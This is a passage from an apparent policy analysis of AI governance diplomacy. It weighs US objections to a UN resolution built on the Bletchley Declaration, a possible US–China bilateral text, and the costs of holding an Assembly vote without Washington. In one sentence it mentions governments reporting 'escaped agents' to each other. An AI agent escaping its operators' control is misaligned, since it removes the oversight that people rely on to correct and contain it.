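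The agreements with China suggest that the objection to safety has weakened since the summer's incidents, since an incident channel only makes sense if the government expects incidents. The objection to the United Nations has not weakened in the same way. Trump did hope the UN would play a constructive role on biological weapons, but in support of an American initiative. Washington's position could be quite different if it proposed the resolution itself, as it did in March 2024. Other governments could test the two objections separately by offering the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm for the Geneva summit's declaration in 2027. If the United States accepted the sentence there, the remaining objection would be to the United Nations as the forum.

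The G7 has no advantage as a forum either. In the Action Plan, the administration names the G7, the United Nations and the OECD among the bodies that have proposed AI governance frameworks, and complains that too many of these efforts promote burdensome regulation or "vague" codes of conduct that don't reflect American values. The United States belongs to the Hiroshima Friends Group, but it might not welcome the Hiroshima Code in the Assembly.

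### Would a bilateral text make the Declaration unnecessary?

Trump seems to prefer this route. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that, at his press conference, he portrayed the United States and China as the only leading players and added that "whoever wins SI wins". If he sees the subject that way, he has little reason to consult 191 other governments. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told the paper that Washington appears to want to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage.

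A bilateral text could also be more useful than the Declaration. Two governments could agree to report escaped agents to each other or to compare their methods for testing models, neither of which the 28 countries at Bletchley promised to do. A reporting channel would be relevant to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, at least if the victim or the developer were in the other country.

But the text doesn't exist yet, and there are reasons to doubt it will appear soon. The two governments have in effect announced the same dialogue twice, in May and in September. Brookings lists matters they still need to settle, such as who takes part, how to treat open-source models, and how the talks relate to chip controls. The chip dispute got worse during the talks. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that new American restrictions took effect on the day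 the leaders met in Shenzhen, and quotes a Taiwanese scholar, Kuo Yu-jen, who thinks Xi's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, also worries that strategic competition will overshadow the dialogue. It notes that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to shape much of the discussion. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the understanding on military AI but thinks the two countries still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios, it is hard to specify which decisions must stay with humans.

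Even a good bilateral text would cover only what Washington and Beijing had agreed between themselves, and other governments would not be party to it. Brookings lists expansion to international cooperation among the questions for the dialogue, so the two could eventually bring in others.

In the same week, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen reaffirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed that sentence in 1985, and the leaders of five nuclear powers repeated it in 2022. Analysts called the new declaration vague, and the sentence was never binding. But it has lasted through several changes of government in Washington and a great deal of hostility, and diplomats still find it worth repeating. A sentence about losing control of AI could spread from a bilateral statement in the same way.

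If that happened, the Declaration would be more useful as a source of wording than as a text to endorse. Both governments have already accepted its sentence on catastrophic harm, so their negotiators could start from it. A sentence that Trump and Xi had agreed to themselves would be much easier to take to the Assembly than one Trump inherited from Biden.

### Whether to hold a vote without the United States

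American opposition in the Assembly looks the most likely of these outcomes for now, unless the administration decides to sponsor the text. The resolution would almost certainly pass anyway. The Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members with only 117 votes in favour, and the panel can work without American approval.

The value of a statement of shared concern depends on who shares it. Most of the leading frontier developers are American. If the United States voted no, the Assembly would be affirming, over the US government's objection, that these companies have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The companies might not mind, since OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security without their government. Other governments could also quote the resolution when writing rules for models sold in their own markets.

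However, a vote could do some damage. The United States is still listed among the countries that agreed to the Declaration, and its silence leaves room for a later government to support the text again. A recorded no would turn that silence into a rejection that officials would have to defend. It would also let China present itself as the responsible power on AI risk without conceding anything, which would be unlikely to encourage Washington to change its mind. An abstention would be much less harmful, and many resolutions that diplomats regard as successes have had a few abstentions.

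American policy could still change. In November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development, VOA reported. Her party had just gained ground in the midterm elections. One member of Congress does not decide how the United States votes at the United Nations, but a government that wanted to regulate AI domestically would have little reason to oppose a non-binding international warning.

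The best reason to put up with the Declaration's vague wording is that both leading AI powers accepted it. If the United States is going to vote against the resolution anyway, the sponsors have much less reason to keep that wording and could ask for outside testing or severe-risk thresholds instead. They would then have to find out whether China would still support the text, which is doubtful given its absence from the Seoul statement. Before circulating a draft, the sponsors would do well to ask Washington privately whether it could at least abstain.
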